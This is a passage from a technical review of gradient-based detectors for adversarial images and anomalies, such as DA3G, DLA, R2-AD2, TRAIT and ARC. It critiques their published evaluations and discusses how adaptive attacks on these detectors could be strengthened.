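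It is also unclear whether the last two layers were the best choice for DA3G. Schulze and colleagues chose them to save computing power, expected them to influence the output most, and left a comparison of layers to future work. Yang and colleagues give a reason to try earlier layers. An adversarial image that the network confidently misclassifies starts out almost identical to its original but ends up in a different class, so its activations must drift away from the original's over many layers. They expected the middle layers to show signs of uncertainty even when the output shows none, and designed ML-LOO to use those signs.

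Using gradients from earlier layers in DA3G might not be enough to exploit this, because a confident prediction shrinks those gradients too. Rescaling the gradients or computing them with a different label might help, but Schulze and colleagues tested neither.

The published results do not show whether gradients or activations work better for detecting unfamiliar attacks. In 2019, DLA trained on DeepFool detected held-out PGD well but held-out Carlini-Wagner poorly, the reverse of DA3G's pattern. However, the DLA tests used different networks and possibly a much milder PGD than the DA3G tests, and Schulze and colleagues did not repeat them with the newer version of DLA.

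## DA3G against attackers who know about it

Schulze and colleagues write in their abstract that DA3G "increases the difficulty of adaptive attacks". They tested this by attacking the target model and the alarm model together. Sperl's thesis describes these attacks in detail. Most of them eventually succeeded, but on MNIST some stopped improving well short of full success. DA3G may protect some images, or the search for adversarial inputs may have got stuck.

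### The designers' own attack

The attacker in this test knows every weight in both networks. For each image, the attacker aims for the class that the target model gives the lowest probability. The attack succeeds only if the target model predicts that class and the alarm model raises no alarm.

The designers pursued both goals at once by attacking the combined function $G$ from 2017, which treats "alarm" as one more class. They used PGD in both norms and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but left out DeepFool because the test required a chosen target class. The alarm models had been trained on 40,000 adversarial inputs made with PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

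The least likely class is a hard target to reach. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can choose among nine classes and should succeed at least as often. As Athalye and colleagues note, targeted attacks are harder for the attacker, so withstanding untargeted attacks is stronger evidence for a defense. DA3G was tested against untargeted attacks from the unaware attacker but not from the adaptive one.

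The function $G$ also fixes the detection threshold at 0. Sperl points out that a tuned threshold might make DA3G more robust. But a lower threshold would also flag more clean images, and the thesis gives no false positive rate for this test. Readers need that rate to judge the protection, because an alarm model that flagged every image would stop every attack.

The designers tuned PGD's step size separately for each network. For l2 PGD on MNIST, they used steps of 0.5 for LeNet5 and 0.075 for KerasExM. The l-infinity steps were at most 0.04 on the greyscale images and 0.0015 on CIFAR-10. These small steps fit l-infinity budgets of 0.3 and 0.03, which is further evidence that the thesis swapped the budgets of the two norms.

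Without DA3G, PGD fooled every target model within the smallest number of steps tested. With DA3G, the results varied by network:

- On MNIST, l-infinity PGD levelled off at 66.8% success against KerasExM after 1,000 steps, and at about 80% against LeNet5. Doubling the number of steps did not help. The l2 version did better.
- On Fashion-MNIST, the results were similar to those on MNIST, with little difference between the two norms.
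- On CIFAR-10, both versions reached 100% against the ResNet. Against KerasExC, l2 PGD levelled off at 96.1% after 100 steps.

DA3G therefore gave the least protection on the photographs, the inputs closest to those a real system would face. The extra steps also do little to deter attackers, because a thousand steps on a network as small as KerasExM take little time on modern hardware.

For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the designers instead measured the average l2 change, which nearly doubled on all three datasets. The average covers only the images on which the attack succeeded, which at first was not all of them. The typicality detector caused about as large an increase on MNIST in 2017. On CIFAR-10, the change stayed at roughly 1 or less. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of an image, a change of 1 shifts each value by less than five brightness levels out of 255.

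### DLA and the effect of attack settings

Sperl also reports Carlini-Wagner attacks on DLA, the detector that reads activations:

| Images and target model | Attack success | l2 change without DLA | l2 change with DLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 44.6% | 2.17 | 4.42 |
| MNIST, KerasExM | 97.6% | 1.51 | 2.72 |
| CIFAR-10, KerasExC | 53.3% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.7% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

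DLA roughly doubled the change needed to fool three of the networks and almost tripled it for the fourth, so DA3G shows no clear advantage over it. Sperl argues that people can plainly see the changes that fooled the protected KerasExM and KerasExC, and that these attacks should therefore not count as successes. The claim about visibility is doubtful for KerasExC, where a change of 0.85 amounts to about four brightness levels per colour value.

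The success rates of 44.6% and 53.3% reflect the attack's weakness more than DLA's robustness. An attacker with no limit on the change could turn the picture into a genuine image of the target class. The target model would classify most such images as the attacker intended, and the alarm model would pass most of them, because both networks treat clean images that way. So a successful change almost always exists, and the attack failed to find it for about half the images. Sperl also writes in the methods chapter that unbounded attacks should succeed "if executed correctly", and that their success rate is therefore not a useful measure of robustness.

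The original paper on DLA gives very different figures for two of the same network types. Sperl and colleagues used other settings for the attack in 2019:

| | 2019 paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, LeNet5** | | |
| Attack success | 99% | 44.6% |
| Increase in l2 change | 62% | 104% |
| Steps per value of $c$ | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Values of $c$ tried | 20 | 5 |
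| **CIFAR-10, KerasExC** | | |
| Attack success | 84.1% | 53.3% |
| l2 change, without and with DLA | 0.14 and 5.06 | 0.43 and 0.85 |
| Steps per value of $c$ | 100 | 200 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Values of $c$ tried | 5 | 3 |

An attack that tries only three or five values of the balancing constant $c$ may not try one large enough to overcome the detector. The networks and the alarm model's output layer may also have differed between the two tests, so the attack settings may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the detector has not been tested reliably, because its measured weakness ranges from 45% to 99%.

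The attack settings were this weak because, according to the thesis, they were chosen to reach 100% success on the unprotected networks and then reused on the protected ones. This makes the two averages comparable, but fooling two networks is harder than fooling one and may need a longer search.

On KerasExC, the 2019 attack needed 36 times the usual change to evade DLA, while the thesis attack evaded it on about half the images with twice the usual change. The 2019 figure therefore probably overstated how hard DLA was to evade. The later success rate also understated how often an attacker can evade it.

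### How to differentiate through a gradient

An attacker who wants to lower the alarm model's score needs to know how the score changes with each pixel. For DA3G, the pixels determine a parameter gradient, and that gradient determines the score. If $r(x) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, \hat{y})$ is the raw gradient for the predicted class $\hat{y}$, and $a$ is the alarm model, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\, a(r(x)) = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} v, \qquad v = \nabla_r\, a$$

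The matrix $\partial r / \partial x$ holds second derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to a weight and once with respect to a pixel. For LeNet5 on MNIST, it has 11,014 rows and 784 columns, or 8.6 million entries. The attacker never has to write it down. It is enough to compute $v$, hold it fixed, and differentiate the single number $v \cdot r(x)$ with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x\, a(r(x)) = \nabla_x \left[\, v \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, \hat{y}) \,\right]$$

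Standard software can do this by running backpropagation through an earlier backpropagation, at a few times the cost of an ordinary gradient.

The attacker doesn't even need this for the last layer, because they can treat the formula for its gradient, $(p - e)h^\top$, as one more layer of the network and differentiate it as usual.

The first of two remaining obstacles is that the label $e$ jumps when the predicted class changes. Suppose two classes are tied at a probability of 0.5. The output errors are (−0.5, 0.5) if the first class counts as the prediction and (0.5, −0.5) if the second does, and the attacker can't predict this jump from derivatives. In a targeted attack, the attacker can avoid the jump by using the target class as the label from the start. DA3G uses the same label once the attack has fooled the target model.

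The other obstacle is confidence. A small change in the activations alters the last-layer gradient by

$$dr_{kj} = h_j \, dp_k + (p_k - e_k)\, dh_j$$

When the target model gives one class nearly all the probability, the probabilities barely change and the errors are close to zero, so both terms are tiny. Changing the pixels then hardly changes the alarm score, and in 32-bit arithmetic some of that change can be lost to rounding. Athalye and colleagues list both vanishing gradients and numerical instability as causes of gradient masking.

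### What ReLU hides

Further back in the network, the ReLU function creates a different problem for the attacker. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes it for attacks on explanation maps, which use the input gradient to mark the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the input gradient of a logit is constant within each piece. The derivative of that gradient is therefore zero, and an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the input to alter the map.

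Parameter gradients are less affected. For example, a network with one neuron might have the output $f(x) = w \cdot \max(0, ux)$, where $w = 2$ and $u = 3$. For every positive $x$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x$ is 6, while the derivative with respect to $w$ is $3x$, which grows with $x$. An attacker can therefore steer the parameter gradient with ordinary gradient-based methods as long as the neuron remains active.

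If $x$ is negative, the neuron is inactive and all these derivatives are zero. They would become nonzero if $x$ turned positive, but nothing computed at the current point indicates this. The mask $m$ of active and inactive neurons has the same effect on the second-to-last layer's gradient. The attacker can tell how the active entries will change, but not which neurons are about to switch on or off. Every further layer adds another mask, so a detector that used gradients from the whole network would hide more from the attacker than DA3G does.

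This hides information from the search without removing any adversarial inputs, and attackers have a simple remedy. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) replaces each ReLU during the attack with the softplus function

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

and then tests the finished image on the original network. With $\beta = 10$, a neuron with an input of −0.1 has a slope of 0.27 instead of 0, and the slope rises to 0.73 at an input of 0.1. The attacker can now see the switch coming. A larger $\beta$ follows the ReLU more closely but gives a useful signal over a narrower range. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* leaves the ReLU itself in place and smooths only its gradient during backpropagation. Sperl mentions no smoothing of either kind in the attacks on DA3G.

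An attacker can also avoid computing second derivatives. On LeNet5, 120 activations determine everything that DA3G's alarm model receives, so the attacker can look for an image whose activations match those of a clean image from the target class. The alarm model would then give both images the same output. The thesis reports no attack of this kind on DA3G.

### A fault in the printed function

The thesis gives two versions of $G$. The one for DA3G is the original from 2017, which computes the alarm output as $(D + 1) \cdot M$, where $D$ is the alarm model's score and $M$ is the largest class logit. This version gives the wrong result whenever $M$ is negative.

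The version for DLA changes the sign of $D$ when $M$ is negative, which is the same as computing

$$G(x)_{N+1} = M + |M| \cdot D$$

With $M = -4$ and $D = 0.5$, this gives −2 instead of −6, so the alarm correctly beats the class logit of −4.

Any softmax classifier can have negative logits, because subtracting the same number from all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attack on $G$ can even lower the logits. With a target logit of 4 and an alarm score of 0.5, the alarm output is 6, which exceeds the target logit by 2. If the attack lowers the target logit to 1 while keeping it the largest, the alarm output falls to 1.5 and the gap shrinks to 0.5, although the alarm score is still 0.5. At a target logit of −1, the alarm output is −1.5, so the image counts as a success under the printed function even though the detector still flags it.

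The effect on the results would depend on how the designers counted successful attacks. If they relied on the output of $G$, they may have counted some flagged images as successes, and DA3G would be more robust than reported. If they checked the alarm score, the search may have wasted effort on useless images, and DA3G would be less robust than reported. Their code may have used the corrected version, though, since the thesis says that the attack on DA3G builds on the one against DLA.

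Even with the correction, an attack can still reduce the gap $|M| \cdot D$ by lowering the logits, because the gap shrinks as $M$ approaches zero. This matters most when the target model is confident, because the alarm score then barely responds to changes in the pixels and the search reduces the gap mainly by lowering the target logit. The attack could converge at a low target logit with the alarm still on.

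### What the plateaus mean

Sperl considers gradient masking unlikely because all the adaptive attacks bypass DA3G given enough effort. This argument is partly convincing, since a detector that gave the attacker no useful gradients would have stopped nearly every attack. PGD reached 100% success on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, so masking can't have hidden much of the detector's weakness there.

But the argument does not cover the images on which the attack failed. On KerasExM, l-infinity PGD never got past DA3G on a third of the MNIST images, and its success on the rest does not show that its gradients were useful on that third. Masking can affect some images and not others, depending for instance on how confident the target model is on each image.

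Doubling the number of steps brought no gain, which shows that the attack did not simply run out of time. But the flat curves don't show that it found the best solution, because a search stuck at a poor one would produce the same curve.

PGD's success rate, unlike Carlini-Wagner's, can level off below 100% because no adversarial input exists within the budget. Raising the budget tests whether this is the cause. With an l-infinity budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, including a clean image of the target class, so success should approach 100%. If it levels off far below that, the search is failing to find adversarial inputs that exist. The designers varied the number of steps and the step size but report only one budget for each norm and dataset.

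The results across datasets give some reason to suspect gradient masking. Against unaware attackers, DA3G was weakest on MNIST, where PGD made the target models so confident that the gradients almost vanished. Against adaptive attackers, it appeared strongest on the greyscale images, including MNIST. Vanishing gradients could explain both results, because the alarm model and the attacker both depend on gradients. However, DA3G resisted about as well on Fashion-MNIST, where it had detected ordinary PGD almost perfectly, so masking may not be the whole explanation. ReLU masks do not fully explain the pattern either. KerasExM has a convolutional layer just before its only dense layer, which could hide many ReLU switches from the attacker, but the ResNet has the same arrangement and offered no lasting resistance.

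Sperl suggests that DA3G could still be useful against attackers limited to smaller changes than those in these tests. That is plausible, but an unprotected network also becomes harder to fool as the allowed changes get smaller. Measuring how much DA3G adds would require testing the network with and without it over a range of limits on the size of the changes.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a fuller test of a more recent detector. The test attacks the whole system with PGD on CIFAR-10, using smooth substitutes for the parts of the detector that block gradients. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector on its own kept a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23%. To check for gradient masking, the paper also reports results for SimBA, an attack that makes up to 1,000 queries to the classifier and uses no gradients. This check is incomplete because SimBA uses only the classifier's output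 and does not try to lower the detector's score. A gradient-free attack on DA3G would need to use both the classifier's output and the detector's score.

Outside researchers do not seem to have published an attack on DA3G. The success rates of 66.8% and 80% are therefore the best that its designers achieved with one type of loss, and a better attack could only raise them.

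## 2022 to 2025: following gradients and losses over time

DA3G computes its score from a single gradient, taken from the finished target model. Several other detectors take a series of measurements and look at how they change. For some of them, the defender saves copies of the network at different moments of its training, called checkpoints, and gives the same input to each copy. For others, the network stays the same and the defender changes the input in small steps. Papers describe both as changes over time, but checkpoints show how the network's response developed during training, while small steps show how the finished network behaves close to one input. (In yet another approach, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, treated a network's layers as the steps of a process and compared the paths that clean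 and adversarial inputs take through them.)

### R2-AD2: the gradients of an autoencoder

*R2-AD2* (Schulze, Sperl and colleagues, 2022) uses raw gradients to find anomalies, such as fraudulent card payments or network intrusions. Some of these anomalies come from attackers, but none have been altered slightly to make a neural network misread them. R2-AD2 also takes its gradients from an autoencoder rather than a classifier. An autoencoder trained only on normal data should reconstruct anomalies badly.

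An autoencoder needs no label, because its loss compares the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the input $x$ itself. If the loss is the squared error and the last layer is linear, the gradient for that layer's weights is

$$\nabla_W L = 2\,(\hat{x} - x)\, h^\top$$

where $h$ again holds the incoming activations. Each entry is an error times an activation, as in a classifier, but the error now measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructed one feature of the input. It becomes small only when the reconstruction is accurate. The confident mistakes that made DA3G's gradients vanish have no direct counterpart here.

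Schulze and colleagues trained the autoencoder on normal data and saved it after 10, 15 and 20 epochs (passes over the training data). R2-AD2 then handles each input in five steps:

1. All three copies of the autoencoder reconstruct the input.
2. Backpropagation gives the gradient of each copy's loss with respect to all of its weights.
3. A batch normalisation layer rescales the entries of the three gradients.
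4. Two layers of LSTM units, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward, take in the gradients in the order of training.
5. Dense layers turn the result into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is highly anomalous.

DA3G uses only the last two layers of its target model, but these autoencoders are small enough for the alarm model to use the whole gradient. The encoder for card payments had layers of 20, 10 and 5 neurons. With 30 input features and a mirrored decoder, such an autoencoder has 1,795 weights and biases, so the alarm model receives three lists of 1,795 numbers.

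With each epoch, the weights fit the normal data more closely. The gradient on a normal input should therefore change in a typical way from one checkpoint to the next, and the gradient on an anomaly should change differently.

Schulze and colleagues found batch normalisation essential because the gradients become small after several epochs. The layer subtracts an average from each entry and divides the result by a typical spread, both estimated from the training data. This would help less with a confident classifier. If most gradients are much larger than the nearly vanishing ones, rescaling leaves the nearly vanishing ones almost indistinguishable from each other.

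The alarm model also needs anomalies to train on. Schulze and colleagues gave it at most 100 real ones, plus an artificial one for every training input, with features drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Real features lie between 0 and 1, and each artificial feature has a 62% chance of falling outside that range. With ten features, the chance that all fall inside is about one in 15,000, so almost every artificial anomaly is easy to recognise. For the normal examples, they held back a quarter of the data from the autoencoder's training, so that the alarm model could learn what gradients look like on normal data the autoencoder has not seen.

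### Ten datasets

The ten test datasets covered card payments, web addresses, forest types, mammograms, four sets of network traffic, and the image sets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In each image set, four of the ten classes counted as normal. In the table, "known" means that the test set contained the same types of anomaly as the training set. The last column covers only seven of the datasets, with test sets that also contained new types of anomaly.

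| Detector | What it uses | Known anomalies in training | Average AUC, known types | Average AUC, known and new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-AD2 | Raw gradients at three checkpoints | 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DevNet | Distance from normal data | 100 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| A³ | Activations of one autoencoder | 100 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Autoencoder | Size of the reconstruction error | None | 0.83 | 0.80 |
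| GradCon | Direction of the gradient | None | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| DeepSAD | Distance from normal data | 100 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

GradCon is the detector from the 2020 paper on backpropagated gradient representations. Schulze and colleagues see its low score as strong evidence that raw gradients are better than hand-made summaries. But R2-AD2 learned from 100 labelled anomalies and GradCon from none, so the comparison also measures the value of the labels. When they gave R2-AD2 fewer labelled anomalies, it needed about ten to outperform the plain autoencoder.

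R2-AD2's lead over DevNet on known types is small enough to be chance, with a p-value of 0.38 across the ten datasets. The lead is clearer in average precision, which is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all levels of recall. This measure therefore gives more weight to false alarms when anomalies are rare. R2-AD2 scored 0.84 and DevNet scored 0.79. On one set of network intrusions, R2-AD2 scored 0.89 and DevNet scored 0.67.

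The AUC of 0.87 overstates how well R2-AD2 detects types of anomaly absent from its training data, because the test sets also included types it was trained on. For web addresses, for example, the alarm model trained on defaced and malicious pages, and the test set added phishing and spam. R2-AD2 averaged 0.92 on the same seven datasets when the training data included every type. Its lead over DevNet in the tests with new types comes entirely from one network traffic dataset, where it scored 0.86 and DevNet scored 0.62. Without that dataset, both average 0.87.

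Schulze and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs or adaptive attackers. Their overview of related work treats detecting adversarial inputs as a separate problem and lists DA3G as work on that problem. Their results therefore show that raw gradients can reveal unusual data, but not that they can reveal an input optimised to look ordinary to the network.

### One checkpoint or three

Schulze and colleagues repeated the test on known anomalies with one, two, three and four checkpoints to find out whether the sequence mattered. The average AUC fell by 6% when they used one checkpoint instead of three. Two checkpoints did better than one, and a fourth brought no improvement. They conclude that the changes in the gradient contain information that a single gradient lacks.

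However, they also replaced the LSTM layers with dense layers in the single-checkpoint version, so part of the drop may come from the different alarm model. They could have kept the LSTM, since it can process a sequence of one item. The single checkpoint was presumably the one from epoch 10, the least trained of the three, because the paper's formula for the sequence starts there.

Even if the extra checkpoints caused the whole gain, their order may not matter. Three copies of an autoencoder make somewhat different errors, and an alarm model can average these out without using the order. Shuffling the gradients before they reach the alarm model, or using three autoencoders trained separately for the same number of epochs, would show whether the gain comes from the order or from averaging.

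In the ablation, using a single checkpoint lowers R2-AD2's AUC by 6%, to about 0.87. This is close to the 0.86 of A³, which uses the activations of one autoencoder, so R2-AD2's advantage over A³ may come mostly from its three checkpoints rather than from gradients. Running A³ with the same three checkpoints would test this.

Using many checkpoints doesn't guarantee a good detector. Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2022), in *TracInAD*, combined the gradients of a variational autoencoder, a type that encodes each input as a probability distribution, into a single number. For a test input $x'$, they computed

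$$s(x') = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, x') \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, x)$$

where $\theta_i$ holds the weights at checkpoint $i$, $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at that point, and $x$ runs over $m$ random training examples. This is the dot product from Gradient Similarity, summed over training. A high value means that training on normal data reduced the loss on $x'$, so a low value suggests an anomaly.

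TracInAD used 25 checkpoints on a set of thyroid records and had the highest F1 score of eight detectors. It scored 0.776 and the next best scored 0.768, but TracInAD's score varied by about 0.05 between runs. On a large set of network traffic, it scored 0.82, while three other detectors scored at least 0.98. TracInAD also sums over checkpoints, which discards any pattern in their order that R2-AD2's alarm model could in principle use.

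### Checkpoints of a classifier

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, had already measured how much a classifier's input gradients vary across training checkpoints. They took the gradient of one class's logit, using the image's labeled class or, if the label was unknown, the class the model predicted. An image's score is the variation at each pixel, averaged over all pixels and compared with other images of the same class. Unlike the gradient of the loss, a logit's gradient doesn't vanish when the model is confident.

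Images with a high score were the most likely to be misclassified when the score was computed over the last three epochs, but the least likely when it was computed over the first three. Agarwal and colleagues explain that easy images dominate the updates early in training and hard ones dominate later. Three late checkpoints gave nearly the same ranking as all the checkpoints, so the method can take little computation.

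They tested the score on unfamiliar and corrupted images, but not on adversarial ones. On handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, its average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.90 for an autoencoder. The test closest to an attack used ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar photographs chosen because classifiers confidently mislabel them. Of these images, 30% fell into the top quarter of the ranking and 24% into the bottom quarter, compared with the 25% expected in each if the score contained no information about them.

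One of the paper's illustrations also seems to be wrong. It shows higher scores near the decision boundary of a network without nonlinear functions. As *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) points out, the input gradient of such a network doesn't depend on the input, so every example gets the same score. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments on photographs, which used ordinary networks with ReLU functions.

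### TRAIT: losses across checkpoints

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, did test a checkpoint method on adversarial inputs, though it follows losses and not gradients. Their detector, TRAIT, uses a copy of the target model from every epoch of training, which meant 104 copies for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The correct label is missing here too, so TRAIT uses the final model's probabilities in its place. For an input $x$ and an earlier checkpoint $k$, the "synthetic loss" is

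$$L_k(x) = -\sum_c p_c^{(K)}(x)\, \log p_c^{(k)}(x)$$

where $p^{(K)}$ are the final model's probabilities and $p^{(k)}$ those of the checkpoint. It is low when the checkpoint agrees with a confident final model.

This may explain how TRAIT can detect confident mistakes. Suppose the final model classifies a PGD image as a turtle with probability 0.9999, so DA3G's gradient almost vanishes. But the attacker fitted the image to the final weights, so an early checkpoint might give "turtle" a probability of only 0.05, for a synthetic loss of about 3. A later checkpoint that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1.

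Early checkpoints also disagree with the final model about many clean images, because they are not yet accurate. Agarwal and colleagues' networks classified only 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly early in training. Gao and colleagues found that the loss curves of clean and adversarial images differed clearly when computed with the correct labels, but overlapped heavily when computed with the synthetic loss.

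They therefore compress the curve to a few numbers with an LSTM autoencoder, then apply a Fourier transform, which describes a signal by its frequencies. Deep SVDD, a one-class detector, learns a compact region that contains the results for clean images and flags anything outside it. The defender chooses the false positive rate in advance. Training required only about 1,000 clean images and no adversarial ones, so none of the attacks in the tests had been used in training.

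The table gives the share of adversarial images that TRAIT caught at a false positive rate of 1%. STL10 is another set of photographs in ten classes, and its images are larger than those in CIFAR-10. The fractions are l-infinity budgets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | STL10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 96.4% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
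| FGSM, 8/255 | 98.3% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| DeepFool | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Boundary | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.1% |

DA3G, by comparison, had done little better than guessing on PGD images when it had not trained on them.

Gao and colleagues tested twelve attacks in all, including some on spoken digits and film reviews, and one that changes the rhythm and intonation of speech. They also attacked networks that predict temperatures or a person's age. The abstract gives a detection accuracy above 97% "in all scenarios", but some results were lower, down to 95.5% for an attack on temperature forecasts.

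TRAIT may also flag clean images that the target model misclassifies, because checkpoints are likely to disagree about them. The clean images used for training included no misclassified ones. This matters for datasets such as STL10, where the target model misclassified 23% of images.

Most of TRAIT's success depends on how it processes the losses. Against BIM on CIFAR-10, the complete detector caught 97.9% of the adversarial images. At the same false positive rate, it caught 87.4% without the compression, 43.2% without the Fourier transform, and 9.3% without either. The large effect of the Fourier transform is puzzling, because TRAIT applies it to the compressed numbers, which are no longer in order of time, so their "frequencies" have no obvious meaning. The transform also adds no information. The gain must come from how Deep SVDD handles the transformed numbers, or from TRAIT dropping some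 information afterwards, and a different one-class detector might not need the transform.

### Attacking TRAIT

Gao and colleagues tested TRAIT against an adaptive attacker who has all the checkpoints and looks for a small change that fools the final model while keeping the series of synthetic losses close to that of the original image. In the strictest version, only 3.3% of attempts fooled the classifier, and TRAIT caught 95.2% of those while wrongly flagging 2.4% of clean images. When the attacker had to train substitute checkpoints, TRAIT caught more than 99%.

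This test is weaker than it looks because it used FGSM, although Carlini and Wagner had asked for strong iterative attacks, and gave the similarity term a single fixed weight. It also made the attacker's task harder than necessary by matching each adversarial image's loss curve to that of its own original, when the curve of any clean image would do, including one from the class the attacker wants. A more direct attack would use PGD to lower the Deep SVDD score itself, since gradients can pass through the checkpoints, the encoder and the Fourier transform.

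As with DA3G, larger budgets would help to show whether suitable images are rare or the search missed them.

### ARC: gradients along the steps of an attack

In *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou and Patel (2022) used a series of steps around one input instead of checkpoints. Their method, Adversarial Response Characteristics (ARC), attacks every input it receives. An untargeted PGD attack often lowers the true class's logit enough to make that class the least likely one. ARC therefore treats the least likely class as the correct label and takes six BIM steps that raise the loss for that label. These steps continue the original attack if the input is a PGD image and begin a new one if it is clean.

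Zhou and Patel expected a network to respond more linearly the further an attack has gone. In a perfectly linear region, the input gradient is the same at every point, so its direction shouldn't change from step to step. ARC computes the Jacobian, a table with the input gradient of every logit, at the starting point and after each step. For one class $n$, it then calculates the cosines

$$s_{ij} = \cos\left(\nabla_x f_n(x + \delta_i),\ \nabla_x f_n(x + \delta_j)\right), \qquad i, j = 0, \dots, 6$$

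where $f_n$ is the logit and $\delta_i$ the total change after $i$ steps. It picks the class with the highest average cosine and fits the curve $A\, e^{-|i-j|/\sigma}$ to its 49 values. This reduces them to two numbers, $A$ and $\sigma$. A large $\sigma$ means that the gradients stay similar over many steps. A support vector machine, a simple classifier, labels the input as clean or adversarial from these two numbers after training on just 50 clean images and 50 BIM images.

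The table shows the share of BIM images that ARC detected when the budget was known, with a false positive rate of at most 2%. Swin is a transformer network for images.

| Images and target model | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0% | 0% | 32% | 79% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0% | 5% | 21% | 92% |
| ImageNet, Swin | 4% | 14% | 77% | 98% |

ARC works best on strong attacks with large budgets, where predicted-class gradients are weakest. It can sometimes also recover the correct class. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, BIM reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Replacing the prediction on flagged images with the least likely class raised accuracy to 62%.

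But small perturbation budgets are enough to fool most classifiers. On CIFAR-10, BIM with a budget of 4/255 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6%, and ARC detected none of the adversarial images. Against Carlini-Wagner, ARC flagged 1.2% of adversarial images, slightly less than its false positive rate of 1.5%.

Zhou and Patel explain that ARC responds only if the original attack resembles its own steps. The attack must take many steps, use the target model's gradients, and use the same type of norm and the same loss as ARC, and its labels must be related to ARC's. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by breaking one of these conditions. For example, BIM with a different loss still reduced the accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, and ARC caught only 2% of the images. Stopping BIM after five steps instead of 100 also worked. At a budget of 16/255, this lowered the detection rate from 79%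 to 7%, and the classifier still got only 4% of the images right.

Zhou and Patel's formal adaptive tests used two attacks that had broken other detectors. One makes an adversarial image's logits match those of an image from another class, and the other searches for adversarial images close to the decision boundary. Neither attack targets the cosines that ARC measures. At the largest budget on CIFAR-10, ARC caught 48% of the images from the first attack and 74% from the second.

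They considered a direct attack on the cosines but judged that it would take too much memory and time. It would require second derivatives, and they assumed that the attacker would compute the full table of them, the Hessian, at all seven points. On ImageNet, one Hessian takes up 84 GiB. On CIFAR-10, one takes 21 seconds to compute, so a 100-step attack with seven Hessians per step would take about 4.1 hours per image.

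As with DA3G, an attacker does not need the full table, because one additional backpropagation through the gradient is enough. By Zhou and Patel's timings, the Jacobians for the whole attack would take about two minutes, and the additional backpropagation should take a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. For ResNet-18, the Hessian they timed would be zero almost everywhere because of the ReLU functions, so the attacker would have to smooth these during the search. The direct attack remains untested, but it is computationally feasible on small images.

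ARC is slow on large problems. It needs a backward pass for every class at every point, or 7,000 passes for one ImageNet photograph, and Zhou and Patel tested only 512 photographs. It also hardly works on networks trained on adversarial inputs, because they respond almost linearly to clean images as well as to adversarial ones.

### What R2-AD2 would need on a classifier

No published study seems to have applied R2-AD2's method to a classifier under attack. The defender would need checkpoints from the target model's training, which rules out most networks downloaded already trained. Three checkpoints take little storage. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or 45 megabytes, so three copies need 135 megabytes, while the 104 copies in TRAIT's main test need 4.7 gigabytes.

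Gao and colleagues reduced the storage needed by keeping only the checkpoints from the first ten epochs and the final model. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection of PGD images fell from 97.5% to 95.1%, so the share of attacks missed nearly doubled, from 2.5% to 4.9%. For RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, they fine-tuned and saved only a small set of added weights. Ten checkpoints then increased storage by about 5%.

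Running time matters more. Gao and colleagues report that TRAIT slows prediction by only 28.5%, but they assume all the checkpoints run in parallel. A VGG16 network took 0.47 milliseconds per image, so running its 105 checkpoints one after another would take about 49 milliseconds. R2-AD2's method would need only three checkpoints, but each requires a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass.

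Choosing better checkpoints could help more than adding more of them. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of methods like the one behind TracInAD, reports that a few checkpoints where the loss on the test input changes a lot generally work better than many evenly spaced ones. R2-AD2 used the same fixed spacing for every dataset.

With a classifier, the missing label would also become a problem again. If each checkpoint used its own prediction as the label, its gradient would be close to zero whenever it was confident, even if it was wrong. Using the final model's prediction at every checkpoint, as TRAIT does, looks more promising. Suppose three checkpoints give "turtle" probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9999 on an altered picture of a whale. The output errors for that class are −0.7, −0.1 and −0.0001. The final gradient is close to zero, but the earliest one is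 large enough to show the pattern of activations.

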